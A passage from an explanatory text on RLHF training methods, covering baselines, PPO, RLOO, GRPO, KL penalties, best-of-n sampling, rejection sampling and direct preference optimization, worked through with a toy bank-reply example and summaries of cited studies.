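| "Letter" | 20% | (0, 0, 0) | (0.15, 0.09, −0.24) |
| Average | | (−0.15, 0.21, −0.06) | (−0.15, 0.21, −0.06) |

No single sample gives the exact gradient, but both sets of estimates average to it.

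### Subtracting a baseline

The number subtracted in the last column is called a baseline. Subtracting it leaves the average unchanged for the same reason that SPIN's updates cancelled. The gradient of the log-probability averages to zero over the model's own samples, so multiplying it by any constant still gives an average of zero.

But the baseline does change the noise. With the raw score, 70% of samples give no information and the other 30% overshoot, so the variance of the second component is 0.103. A baseline of 0.3 lowers it to 0.034, a reduction that would otherwise take three times as many samples. The variance of the third component rises from 0.008 to 0.016, but the total variance over all three components falls by half.

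A baseline matters even more when the score comes from a reward model. The Bradley–Terry loss fixes only the differences between scores, so the model could just as well score the three replies 1, 2 and 1. The exact gradient would be the same, but the variance of the second component would be 0.607 without a baseline. Each sample would raise the probability of the reply drawn, even if it was "wait", and this would be corrected only over many samples, because "call" gets a larger increase. A baseline of 1.3 brings the variance back to 0.034.

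Noise can also do lasting damage. Williams describes a simple two-choice version of the algorithm that always settles on one choice. It can settle on the worse one, even though its average update always favours the better one. Williams's theorem holds for any baseline that doesn't depend on the sampled answer, so it provides no basis for choosing among them. In experiments, though, a baseline that followed recent scores could make learning much faster.

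### Imitation with positive and negative weights

In code, a developer usually writes the policy gradient as a loss. *Soft Tokens, Hard Truths* (2025) gives it in this form:

$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} A_i \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x), \qquad A_i = r(x,y_i) - b.$$

Here $b$ is the baseline and $A_i$ is the advantage, which is held constant during differentiation. If every $A_i$ were 1, this would be the supervised loss with the model's own answers as the demonstrations. Policy-gradient training is therefore imitation with weights that can be negative. In the bank example, the weight is 0.7 for "call" and −0.3 for each of the others. The model's own poor answers provide the examples marked as bad that demonstrations lack.

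A negative weight pushes the model away from the sampled reply without identifying a better one. When the model samples "letter", the update lowers that reply's logit by 0.24 and raises the logit of "wait" by 0.15, although "wait" is just as bad. Only averaging over many samples corrects this.

A simpler approach is to discard the bad answers and imitate the good ones. Zhu, Su and colleagues (2025) show in *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* that when the good answers come from a fixed reference model, imitating them raises a lower bound on the average score, but the bound becomes looser as the model moves away from the reference. For the bank, if $p$ is the current probability of "call", the bound is 0.3 × (1 + ln(p/0.3)). At $p = 0.3$ it equals the true average score. At $p = 0.9$ it is only 0.63 and rises a third as fast as the true average. Imitating a fixed set of good samples therefore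 approximates the policy gradient closely at first, but less well later.

There is also some evidence that the discarded answers are useful. *Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues, 2024) compared a method that imitates only the best of several fresh samples with one that uses all of them. Using all the samples worked better on every dataset and model in the paper.

### What PPO, leave-one-out REINFORCE and GRPO add

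**PPO** (proximal policy optimization, 2017) was the standard algorithm in early RLHF work, including the summarization study by Stiennon and colleagues. It adds a trained baseline and a way to reuse samples.

Plain REINFORCE uses each batch of answers for one update and then discards it, because the formula requires samples from the current policy. PPO takes several steps on the same batch, typically two to four. To correct for the change in the policy, it multiplies each token's advantage by the ratio of the token's current probability to its probability when the model wrote it. If $\rho_t$ is that ratio, PPO maximizes the average of

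$$\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\, A_t\big),$$

where clip keeps the ratio between the two limits. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, the bank's model would stop raising the probability of "call" on the current batch once it had gone from 0.30 to 0.36. Similarly, it would stop lowering "wait" at 0.40. If an update moved either probability in the wrong direction, nothing would prevent the next one from reversing it.

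PPO's baseline comes from a critic, a second model that predicts the final score from an unfinished answer. Suppose its predictions as an answer grows are 0.3, 0.3 and 0.8, and the finished answer scores 1.0. In the simplest version, the token that raised the prediction from 0.3 to 0.8 gets an advantage of 0.5, and the token before it gets 0. If the critic's predictions are good, this is more informative than giving every token the same 0.7, the final score minus the first prediction. A setting called $\lambda$ controls how much PPO relies on the critic's predictions. At 0 it relies on them fully, and at 1 it uses the actual final score and subtracts the critic's prediction only as a baseline.

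The critic takes a lot of memory. In *Lecture 3* of a course on RLHF, Lambert lists the four models PPO keeps in memory: the policy, the critic, the reference model and the reward model.

**Leave-one-out REINFORCE** (RLOO) computes the baseline without a critic. The model writes several answers to each prompt, and the baseline for each answer is the average score of the others. Suppose four samples from the bank's model include one "call", so the scores are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The baseline for "call" is 0, giving it an advantage of 1, while each other answer has a baseline of 1/3 and an advantage of −1/3. The baseline adjusts to the prompt's difficulty. Lambert notes that leaving an answer's own score out of its baseline keeps the gradient estimate unbiased.

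Ahmadian and colleagues argued that RLHF needs few of PPO's components. They trained models including Llama-7B to write summaries and helpful replies, and found that a basic policy gradient beat PPO by 3.2% to 20.3% in win rate. PPO performed best with $\lambda$ at 1, the setting that relies least on the critic. Clipping affected less than 5% of the loss in each batch, and removing it made no meaningful difference. They suggested that a pretrained model already concentrates its probability on a few sensible tokens, so its gradient estimates are much less noisy than those of a robot learning from scratch.

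**GRPO** (group relative policy optimization) also compares several answers to the same prompt, but it keeps PPO's clipping. DeepSeek introduced it in 2024 for mathematics. The advantage of answer $i$ is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)},$$

so in the group above, "call" gets 1.73 and each of the others gets −0.58. Without the division, the advantages would be the same as RLOO's apart from a constant factor.

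The division can also magnify noise. If a reward model scores four answers 0.54, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.50, GRPO gives them the same advantages, 1.73 and −0.58, as it would if the first answer were right and the other three wrong. The difference of 0.04 may be only noise, which is a reason for caution when combining GRPO with learned scores. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026), on a model trained with a variant of GRPO, gives a similar reason for using only tasks that a program can check: the noise in a reward model "could dominate the gradient signal".

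### What the KL penalty does

The KL penalty subtracts a charge from an answer's score for moving away from the reference model:

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta\,\Delta(x,y), \qquad \Delta(x,y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x).$$

Here $\Delta$ is how much higher the answer's log-probability is under the policy than under the reference model. Averaged over the policy's answers, it is the KL divergence of the policy from the reference model, and $\beta$ sets the price. (The next section gives the policy that best balances the score against the penalty.)

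With $\beta = 0.1$, if training raises the probability of "call" from 0.3 to 0.9, the penalty is 0.1 × ln 3 = 0.11, which is small compared with the reply's score of 1. Suppose a string of gibberish also scores 1 because of a flaw in the reward model. If the reference model would produce it once in a million times and the policy produces it half the time, the penalty is 0.1 × ln 500,000 = 1.31, which is more than the score. The penalty therefore discourages replies the reference model would almost never produce, while leaving the policy room to choose among those it already produces fairly often. It protects much less against flattery, which a reference model may produce readily.

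Clipping compares the policy only with the version that generated the current batch, so the policy can still drift a long way over many batches. The KL penalty discourages this drift by comparing the policy with a fixed model from the start of training. PPO normally subtracts the penalty from the score, whereas GRPO adds it to the loss as a separate term. Lambert considers the penalty critical when scores come from a learned model, but notes that developers often weaken or remove it when a program can check the answers, because there is less for the policy to exploit.

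### What developers use now

GRPO and its variants became the usual choice in 2025 and 2026, especially for reasoning. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026), a survey, calls GRPO a turning point because removing the critic saved memory. PPO remains in use for general RLHF, and RLOO is common in research. Some variants change the clipping. GSPO uses one average ratio for a whole answer, so that a single token with an extreme ratio can't dominate the update. CISPO limits each token's weight without cutting off its gradient.

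Developers also apply GRPO to open-ended requests. *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends it to circular preferences, where people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. The method scores each answer on several dimensions and compares the answers in a group on each dimension separately. On AlpacaEval 2.0, an 8-billion-parameter model trained this way won 56.5% of comparisons, adjusted for length. That was 14.6 percentage points more than when it was trained using GRPO with an ordinary Bradley–Terry reward model.

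Groups may not be necessary. With 128 answers per update, a developer can sample four answers to each of 32 prompts, or one answer to each of 128 prompts with the batch average as the baseline. *FlashREINFORCE* (2026) compared the two on competition mathematics. Over 30 evaluations, the single-answer version scored 0.43 percentage points higher on average, but late in training the grouped version led by 0.22 points. The better baseline from grouping and the wider range of prompts from single answers seem to help about equally.

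Single answers have an advantage in large training runs, where some machines generate answers while others update the model. A group can't be used until its slowest answer is finished, and *Li²SAO* (2026) points out that this delay leaves the samples further out of date. The case that Ahmadian and colleagues made against clipping is also weaker in such runs, because in their tests the policy had barely changed since generating the samples. In the FlashREINFORCE comparison, it had been updated about four times since then.

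### One number for a whole answer

RLOO and GRPO give every token in an answer the same advantage. If a 300-token reply contains one false sentence and scores badly, training lowers the probability of the 280 harmless tokens as well as the 20 in the false sentence. Over many samples, the harmless phrases also appear in good replies and their updates roughly cancel, while the false sentence appears mostly in bad ones. This works but takes many samples. Williams had already found the method "especially slow" on tasks with many steps and a single final score, because it spreads credit evenly over all the steps. The problem is worse for AI agents, which may make dozens of tool calls before receiving a score.

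It is therefore surprising that methods without a critic work as well as they do. *Value-Gradient Hypothesis of RL for LLMs* (Asadulaev, Ognev and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation based on the information that backpropagation carries through the model. At each position, a language model computes a hidden state, a list of numbers from which it predicts the next token. A mechanism called attention lets later positions use the hidden states of earlier ones. When software differentiates the log-probability of a late token, the gradient travels back along these connections, so an early position receives information from every later token whose prediction used its hidden state.

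Their hypothesis is that this signal approximates the value gradient, which is the rate at which the expected final score would change if the hidden state changed slightly. They show that the two are equal on average in an idealized model with continuous outputs and added noise. In a real language model, one route is missing, since a hidden state also affects later positions through the sampled token, and no derivative passes through sampling. They bound the resulting error at each position by

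$$C \sqrt{\frac{H}{\log |V|}},$$

where $H$ is the entropy of the next-token probabilities, $|V|$ is the size of the vocabulary and $C$ is a constant that depends on the model. With 50,000 tokens, the square root is 0.31 for a choice with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. For a choice where one token has 99% and another 1%, it is 0.07. If most tokens in an answer are nearly certain, most of the missing signal should be small.

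The hypothesis also predicts that reinforcement learning should help most when the model transmits a strong signal and already produces some answers much better than its average. Asadulaev and colleagues tested this on 20 versions of a 1-billion-parameter model saved at different points in pretraining. The task was to copy one of four labels, and the score was the probability the model gave to the right one. Their prediction had a rank correlation of about 0.60 with the actual gains from GRPO.

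That is weak support for the larger claim, and the researchers call the set-up partly toy-like. The answer was a single token, so the experiment could not show whether credit propagates across a long text. The score was also differentiable, unlike a human judgement. The policy gradient is correct on average whether or not the hypothesis holds, but it is still uncertain why it needs fewer samples than older theory suggests.

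### Expensive samples and flat scores

Every update requires new text, and long answers are slow to generate. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Beam, an open-weight model from the company Reflection, made more than 100 million attempts at tasks during four weeks of training on about 10,500 GPUs. That is roughly four minutes of GPU time per attempt, including the updates.

Many of those samples can be wasted, because the advantages are all zero when every answer in a group gets the same score. The bank's model has a 30% chance of replying well, so about a quarter of its groups of four will be all good or all bad. If a model answers a prompt well 1% of the time, 85% of groups of 16 will contain no good answer. Beam's developers removed tasks that produced mostly failures or mostly full marks, and Bansal and colleagues drew new samples whenever a group's rubric scores were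 identical.

Better sampling can't fix a model that almost never produces a good answer, because the exact gradient is also close to zero. For the bank's good reply, the gradient is $p(1-p)$, which is 0.21 at a probability of 30% but only 0.001 at 0.1%. Developers can change the formula so that a group of failures still produces an update, for example by giving every failure a negative advantage. This moves the model away from its failures but doesn't show it a good answer. *SLAI T-Rex-V2* (2026) reports a test of three remedies for groups with no signal, after which its developers kept the standard group average. Demonstrations are often the better remedy, since they can supply a first good answer to build on.

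The quantity $p(1-p)$ is also the variance of a score that is 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows that low variance slows training in general. If a reward model gives nearly the same score to all the answers a policy is likely to write, training is slow, however accurate the reward model is. The paper proves that the time needed to raise the average score by a given amount grows at least as fast as $V^{-1/3}$, where $V$ is the variance of the score over the policy's answers. Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 makes this minimum time ten times as long.

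Accuracy does not prevent this, because it depends only on ranking. A reward model could score the bank's replies 0.50, 0.51 and 0.49 and give −1 to gibberish that the language model never writes. It would rank "call" first every time, but most of the range in its scores would lie between the bank's replies and the gibberish.

To test this, Razin and colleagues used a strong reward model in place of human judgement and trained five other reward models on its labels. They made another scorer by compressing the strong model's scores without changing their order. All the scores were on a common scale, so differences in variance were not just due to larger numbers. The five trained models correctly ranked between 59% and 66% of pairs of the policy's own answers, with variances from 0.31 to 0.63. The compressed scorer ranked every pair correctly but had a variance of 0.11.

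In an experiment that trained a 2.8-billion-parameter policy with RLOO, the perfectly accurate scorer raised the true score significantly more slowly than less accurate ones. For the first couple of passes through the data, training on one of the imperfect scorers raised the true score more than training on the true score did. After one pass, the gain in true score had a correlation of 0.83 with variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's answers. These correlations cover only six scorers, one of them built to demonstrate the effect, so they are weak evidence about reward models in general.

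The advantage of the inaccurate models was also temporary. With longer training, the true score stopped improving sooner and could start to fall. In another experiment, training with the public reward model that had the highest variance raised that model's own score the most, but the model was inaccurate and the true score did not improve. A useful reward model has to rank answers well and give them clearly different scores, and how much the scores differ depends on which policy writes the answers. A developer can check this spread before training by scoring a dozen or so of the policy's answers to each prompt. GRPO's division by the standard deviation should make up for some of the compression when scores are close together, but it enlarges the reward model's noise by the same factor.

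### Changing the parameters instead of the words

Evolution strategies estimate the gradient without backpropagation. Software makes several copies of the model, adds small random changes to the parameters of each, and scores the answers that the copies write. It then moves the original model toward the changes that scored well:

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) \approx \frac{1}{N\sigma} \sum_{i=1}^{N} J(\theta + \sigma \epsilon_i)\, \epsilon_i.$$

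Here $\epsilon_i$ is a list of random numbers, one for each parameter, and $\sigma$ sets the size of the changes. The formula comes from the same log-derivative identity, applied to random parameters instead of random words. We can see why it works in the bank's model. Raising the logit for "call" by 0.1 increases the average score from 0.300 to 0.321, and lowering it by 0.1 reduces the average to 0.279. The slope is 0.042/0.2 = 0.21, the same as the exact gradient.

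The method needs neither the probability of an answer nor the stored intermediate results that backpropagation uses, so it may be an option for models whose answer probabilities are impractical to compute. But each copy changes every parameter at once and returns only one average score, so the estimate for any single parameter is very noisy. Each copy also has to write enough answers for its average to be reliable, and if all the copies score the same, the developer again can't tell which way to change the parameters.

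## Using judgements without reinforcement learning

Policy gradients and evolution strategies both need newly scored samples throughout training. A developer can use comparisons, or a reward model trained on them, in simpler ways. The language model can write several answers to each request and show the user only the best one, or the developer can fine-tune it on its best answers. A third method, direct preference optimization (DPO), trains the language model directly on the comparisons.

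### Keeping the best of several answers

Best-of-$n$ sampling draws $n$ answers to each request and returns the one the reward model scores highest, leaving the model itself unchanged. The bank's model replies "Call this number now" 30% of the time. If the reward model scores that reply highest, the user sees it whenever it appears at least once among the $n$ answers. The probability of this is $1 - 0.7^n$, which is 76% for four samples and 99.7% for sixteen.

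Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, give the general rule for answers that all have different scores. Let $F(y)$ be the probability that a single sample scores no higher than $y$, and $F^-(y)$ the probability that it scores lower. Then the user sees $y$ with probability

$$\pi^{(n)}(y \mid x) = F(y)^n - F^-(y)^n.$$

The first term is the chance that no sample beats $y$, and the second removes the cases where every sample falls below it.

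The gains from extra samples shrink quickly. Suppose the model writes one more answer to compare with the best of $n$. All $n+1$ answers have the same chance of scoring highest, so the best of $n$ wins $n/(n+1)$ of the time. The best of four wins 80% of the time, the best of sixteen 94%, and the best of a hundred 99%. These are wins by the reward model's scores, and people may disagree with them.

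Beirami and colleagues also show that $\log n - (n-1)/n$ is only an upper bound on the KL divergence of best-of-$n$ from the original model. Many earlier papers, including the study of over-optimization by Gao, Schulman and Hilton, treated it as the exact value. The bank's system can at most say "call" every time, which is a divergence of ln(1/0.3) = 1.20, but the formula gives 1.84 for sixteen samples and keeps growing as $n$ increases. For long answers the error is tiny, because the model rarely writes the same text twice.

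If the reward model overrates some kind of answer, drawing more samples makes that kind more likely to be chosen. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) studies this problem and proposes choosing among the samples more cautiously, by limiting how far the choice can move from what the model usually writes.

### Training on the best answers

A developer can generate the extra samples once, during training, instead of at every request. In rejection sampling, the model answers a set of prompts several times, a reward model picks the best answers, and the developer fine-tunes the model on them with the ordinary supervised loss. Lambert calls it one of the most widely used and least documented methods of training on preferences. Meta used it for Llama 2 Chat.

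*Whatever Remains Must Be True* (2025) shows that when a checker filters the answers, this training minimizes the forward KL from the original model's correct answers to the new model. The new model is therefore trained to cover everything in the filtered set. That set is finite, so the new model can overfit to it, and it comes from the original model, which also wrote many answers that the checker rejected.

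In *Is it RL or Data?*, Chaudhry (2026) measured how well this fine-tuning performs compared with GRPO. The task was to apply a series of filters and transformations to a range of integers and report a single number. Both methods trained the same 4-billion-parameter model on the same 73 prompts with the same checker. Chaudhry tried nine combinations of settings for the fine-tuning on these prompts and only one for GRPO, so that poorly chosen fine-tuning settings could not explain a win for GRPO.

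| Training | Test problems solved |
|---|---|
| None | 67.3% |
| Fine-tuning on correct answers, sampled once | 66.9% |
| Fine-tuning in three rounds, with new samples each round | 70.1% |
| GRPO | 77.8% |

Resampling from the current model closed about 30% of the gap. GRPO refreshed its samples 300 times instead of three and also learned from wrong answers, so the experiment can't separate the effects of those two differences. One problem with fine-tuning was that easy prompts supplied most of the correct answers. In a larger set of 100 prompts, about a third were hard, but they produced only 595 of the 7,961 answers that passed the checker.

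Given 64 attempts at each problem, the untrained model solved 98 of the first 100 test problems at least once, while the GRPO models solved about 96, a difference that could be chance. A developer with a perfect checker and plenty of computing time could therefore have done very well with best-of-64. However, this was one synthetic task with an answer key, and a reward model would pick out the right attempt less reliably.

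### The best policy under a KL penalty

DPO starts from a result about the goal that RLHF normally pursues. For one prompt, the goal is to find the policy $\pi$ that maximizes the average score minus the KL penalty:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right].$$

The answer has an exact formula. Take the reference model's probability for each answer, multiply it by the exponential of the score divided by $\beta$, and rescale so that the results sum to one:

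$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

To see why this is the best policy, take logarithms and solve for the score:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

Putting this into the goal makes the reference model cancel, which leaves

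$$\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*).$$

The first term doesn't depend on the policy. The KL divergence is zero if $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$ and positive otherwise, so no other policy does better.

Suppose the reference model answers well 70% of the time and badly 30% of the time, good answers score 1, bad ones score 0, and $\beta = 0.5$. The good answer gets a weight of 0.7 × e² = 5.17 and the bad one keeps its 0.3. After rescaling, the good answer has a probability of 5.17/5.47 = 94.5%, whereas imitating demonstrations with the same mix would leave it at 70%. The score minus the penalty is 0.850 at this optimum, compared with 0.700 for a policy that stayed at 70% and 0.822 for one that always answered well, whose penalty is larger.

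With a smaller $\beta$, the developer relies more on the score. The probability of the good answer rises to only 79% at $\beta = 2$, but to 99.7% at $\beta = 0.2$. An answer that the reference model never gives stays at zero whatever its score.

Nobody can use the formula directly to generate answers, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible text. PPO and similar methods instead move toward $\pi^*$ by sampling.

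### From the optimum to DPO

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) shows how to avoid computing $Z(x)$. Every policy is the best one for some score, and the equation above gives that score. A developer can therefore treat the policy as a reward model and train it on comparisons.

The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between the scores of two answers to the same prompt. Both scores contain the same $\beta \log Z(x)$, so it cancels. What remains is the policy's implied score for each answer:

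$$s_\theta(y) = \beta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \beta \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x).$$

DPO puts these implied scores into the reward model's loss. If $y_w$ is the answer that a labeller chose and $y_l$ the other one, the loss is

$$L_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\log \sigma\big(s_\theta(y_w) - s_\theta(y_l)\big).$$

Both answers already exist when training begins, so ordinary backpropagation gives the gradient. Training needs no sampling, no separate reward model and no critic.

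DPO arrives at the same policy as before. In the example, a score difference of 1 means that 73% of people choose the good answer. If DPO trains on many such choices, it reaches its minimum where the policy's implied score difference is also 1:

$$0.5\left(\ln\frac{p}{0.7} - \ln\frac{1-p}{0.3}\right) = 1, \quad\text{which gives}\quad p = 0.945.$$

The gradient raises the log-probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one. The size of each update depends on how wrong the policy's implied scores were. At the start, the policy equals the reference model, so the implied scores are equal and every comparison has a weight of 0.5. At the optimum, a choice that agrees with the implied scores has a weight of 0.27, and one that contradicts them has a weight of 0.73. Since 73% of choices agree with the scores, the two kinds of update cancel. Rafailov and colleagues found that a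 model could degenerate when they left this weighting out.

In practice, most pairs of answers have only one label. If every label for a pair favours the same answer, no finite score difference minimizes the loss. Long training can then push the rejected answer's probability toward zero, whatever the value of $\beta$. Developers therefore usually stop training early.

In the first experiments on summarising Reddit posts, GPT-4 rated DPO's summaries better than human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO's. People preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's 58% of the time. Fine-tuning on only the preferred summary from each pair hardly improved the model, which suggests that much of the information comes from the rejected ones.

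The evidence on conversation was weaker. Rafailov and colleagues could not get the public PPO model they tried to outperform a model without PPO training, so they used best-of-128 as a stand-in for PPO. DPO matched or beat best-of-128, but this is little evidence of how it would compare with well-tuned PPO. None of the models had more than 6 billion parameters.

### What the comparisons leave open

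DPO controls only the answers that appear in its comparisons. Suppose people compare the bank's "call" and "wait" replies but never see "send us a letter". With $\beta = 0.5$ and a score difference of 1, the loss is lowest when "call" is 4.4 times as likely as "wait". All three policies below have this ratio.

| Policy | "Call" | "Wait" | "Letter" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best policy if "letter" scores 0 | 76% | 17% | 7% |
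| "Letter" stays where it was | 65% | 15% | 20% |
| "Letter" takes over | 8% | 2% | 90% |

The comparisons give no reason to prefer the first policy to the last. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026), a survey of the mathematics, gives a similar example and advises against DPO when the comparisons cover the possible answers poorly. A real model shares its parameters across all answers, so training on two of them also changes the probability of the third, but not necessarily in the right direction.

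RLHF protects against this in two ways. Its reward model scores "letter" as soon as the policy writes it, though the score may be wrong. Its KL penalty also applies to the policy's own samples, so it penalizes raising the probability of "letter" from 20% to 90%.

*Ultra-DPO* (2026) shows the consequence in a real run. The researchers trained a model with DPO on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public collection of comparisons between chatbot answers. The model kept getting better at telling which answer people had preferred in pairs it had not seen. But its own answers, measured by how often they beat the reference model's, improved for a while and then got worse. A developer who used accuracy on held-out comparisons to decide when to stop would have trained for too long.

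The obvious remedy is to collect comparisons of the current policy's answers. In online DPO, also called iterative DPO, the current policy generates several answers to each prompt, a reward model picks the best and the worst, and the policy trains on that pair with the ordinary DPO loss. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) analyses this procedure theoretically and attributes its advantage to each round improving the coverage of the next.

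### Why should fresh samples help?

Online DPO needs no new human judgements, because the reward model labels the new pairs. All of the reward model's information about people's preferences comes from the original comparisons, so it is not obvious that using it should work better than training directly on those comparisons.

Swamy and colleagues prove that under ideal conditions it gains nothing. They assume that the reward model can represent exactly the scores that some policy implies, that training finds the true optimum, and that the model can represent the resulting policy. Then, with $\beta = 1$ and $\hat r$ as the reward model that best fits the comparisons,

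$$\hat\pi_{\text{DPO}} = \arg\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[\hat r(x,y)\big] - \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \hat\pi_{\text{RLHF}}.$$

This holds for any number of comparisons, even if they cover the possible answers poorly. In the two-answer example, 73% of people chose the good answer, so a reward model learns to score it 1 point higher than the other. Reinforcement learning then raises the probability of the good answer to 94.5%. DPO reaches the same probability in one step.

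Processing data can lose information but can't add any, a general result known as the data processing inequality. A reward model can therefore contain no more information about human preferences than the comparisons it was trained on, and sampling from the policy collects no new human judgements. However, one training procedure may make better use of the same information than another.

In practice, online training repeatedly did better. Swamy and colleagues cite several studies from 2024 that found this and proposed explanations. Tang and colleagues ruled out other causes and concluded that feedback on a policy's own answers is inherently more useful. Xu and colleagues compared DPO with PPO and pointed to poor coverage and a harder optimization problem. Tajwar and colleagues argued that online methods do better when the highest-scoring answers lie outside the range of the comparison data.

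### An experiment with the same data and the same optimizer

Many earlier studies compared DPO with PPO, which differ in much more than the source of their text. Swamy and colleagues therefore used the DPO loss for both the online and offline versions. They trained Pythia models, a family of small open models, on the summarization comparisons that Stiennon and colleagues had collected. The reward model started from the same fine-tuned model as the policy and was trained on the same comparisons. For the online version, the policy generated 25 summaries of each post, and the ones the reward model scored highest and lowest formed the new pair.

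Online training had a win rate 10 to 12 percentage points higher, as judged by GPT-4o. The gap stayed about the same when the researchers trained both versions on smaller fractions of the comparisons. A round of online training also improved a policy that had already been through offline DPO, again without new human data. To check that the policy was not just exploiting quirks in GPT-4o's judgements, the researchers calculated how well each policy met the original training objective of fitting the comparisons while staying close to the reference model. The online policy did better on that too.

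This result shows a benefit from combining a separate reward model with fresh text. It is not evidence for PPO or any other policy gradient method, because both sides of the comparison used DPO.

The set-up also let the researchers test the explanations from 2024. Both versions had the same penalty for moving away from the reference model, so it could not explain the gap. Nearly tripling the number of prompts for online training barely changed the result, which is evidence against the idea that extra samples simply made the optimization easier. The researchers also tested whether the gap arose because reward models benefit more than policies from varied data. They replaced the human comparisons with a narrow set, in which one policy wrote all the summaries and GPT-4o labelled them, and an online round after offline DPO still brought an improvement.

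They agreed with Tajwar and colleagues that reward models generalize better, and found the difference even on held-out comparisons of the same kind as the training data. A separate reward model predicted people's choices better than a policy acting as its own reward model, and was better at picking the best of many samples. But this did not explain why the reward model did better, because the two had started from the same model and used the same data.

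### Is a judge easier to learn than a writer?

Their explanation is that a good judge of summaries is simpler than a good writer of them. A judge needs to notice whether the main point is there and whether anything is false, while a writer has to choose every word, giving each a probability that reflects how good the finished summary is likely to be. DPO has to learn all of this from the comparisons. The two-stage method learns the simpler judge first, then searches only among policies that are best according to some simple judge. This leaves far fewer candidates, so it can learn a better policy from the same comparisons.

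In support of this, Swamy and colleagues found that a reward model much smaller than the policy worked about as well for choosing among the policy's summaries as one the same size as the policy. They then made two predictions about when the advantage should disappear.

In one test, the summaries were only two words long, so writing one was hardly more complicated than judging one. An online round on top of offline DPO raised the win rate by about 1 point. In the other test, the score was ROUGE-L, which measures overlap with a human-written reference summary. A judge would need to know the reference summary for each post, and anyone who knew it could write it down. Online training brought no improvement in this test.

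Both results fit the explanation, but neither is decisive. Two-word summaries leave little room for any method to improve. With ROUGE-L, the reward model is not given the reference summary, and that alone may keep it from learning a useful score. The numbers are also not quite comparable, because these tests started from a policy already trained with DPO, whereas the gap of 10 to 12 points is for online training that started from the fine-tuned model.

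*Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) challenges part of this account. It tests whether a policy judges badly because it also has to learn to write. The task was to find a Hamiltonian cycle, a route through a network of connected points that visits every point once and returns to the start. Producing such a route is believed to be much harder than checking one. A policy trained on pairs of valid and invalid routes picked the valid one 99.3% of the time on new networks, slightly more often than a separate reward model (98.0%). Yet the policy could not produce a single valid route.

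A policy can score every correct answer higher than every incorrect one by a margin $\delta$ while multiplying the total probability of the correct answers by at most $e^{\delta/\beta}$. With $\delta = 1$ and $\beta = 0.5$, that is a factor of 7.4. If the correct answers started with a total probability of one in a billion, it can stay below one in a hundred million even when the policy ranks every pair correctly.

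Razin and colleagues attribute the weakness instead to a dependence on particular words. They trained models on replies that agreed or disagreed with a statement, then tested them on paraphrases of those replies. The separate reward models ranked all the paraphrases correctly, while the policies were right only about 2% of the time, far below the 50% expected from guessing. A separate reward model bases its score on an internal representation of the whole reply, which is similar for replies with similar meanings. A policy's score is the sum of its token log-probabilities. Raising the probability of "I agree" lowers the probability of other words in that position, such as "Absolutely", so training can lower the score of a reply that means the same thing.

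The effect was milder with ordinary chat data. Across six models, separate reward models did better than policies on paraphrased and translated answers, but policies did as well or better when the subject changed to mathematics or code.

This study shows that a policy can become a good judge without becoming a good writer, which removes one argument for the view that judging is easier to learn. But it doesn't refute the claim that learning to write well takes more comparisons. Reliance on particular words also doesn't readily explain why the advantage of online training should vanish for two-word summaries. Both accounts may be partly right, and both support training a separate reward model.

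### Using the reward model without fresh text

If the benefit comes from having a separate reward model, a developer might get some of it without any new samples. Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026) tested this in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*. They trained a reward model on the comparisons, then used it to soften the labels on the same pairs. If the reward model gave the chosen answer a 69% chance of being preferred, DPO trained partly towards 69% instead of treating the choice as certain.

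They trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on HH-RLHF. A larger reward model replaced the human judge, so they could flip a chosen share of the labels at random. The table gives each method's win rate against the starting model.

| Method | Labels not flipped | 30% flipped | 45% flipped | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | 78.6% | 66.0% | 52.1% | 0.9 hours |
| Offline DPO with softened labels | 82.7% | 71.4% | 54.2% | 1.6 hours |
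| Online DPO, three rounds | 84.3% | 67.2% | 16.8% | 2.7 hours |

By this measure, softening the labels recovered about 70% of the advantage of online training. Against the preferred answers in the dataset, which were harder to beat, it recovered only about 40%. Offline DPO won 47.9% of these comparisons, offline DPO with softened labels won 53.2%, and online DPO won 61.1%. Fresh text therefore seems to add a benefit beyond that of softened labels.

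In the last column of win rates, where 45% of labels were flipped, the reward model was so poor that online training made the policy much worse than when it started. Each round trained the next policy on the reward model's guesses as if they were certain. Offline DPO learned little from such data but did not make the policy worse.

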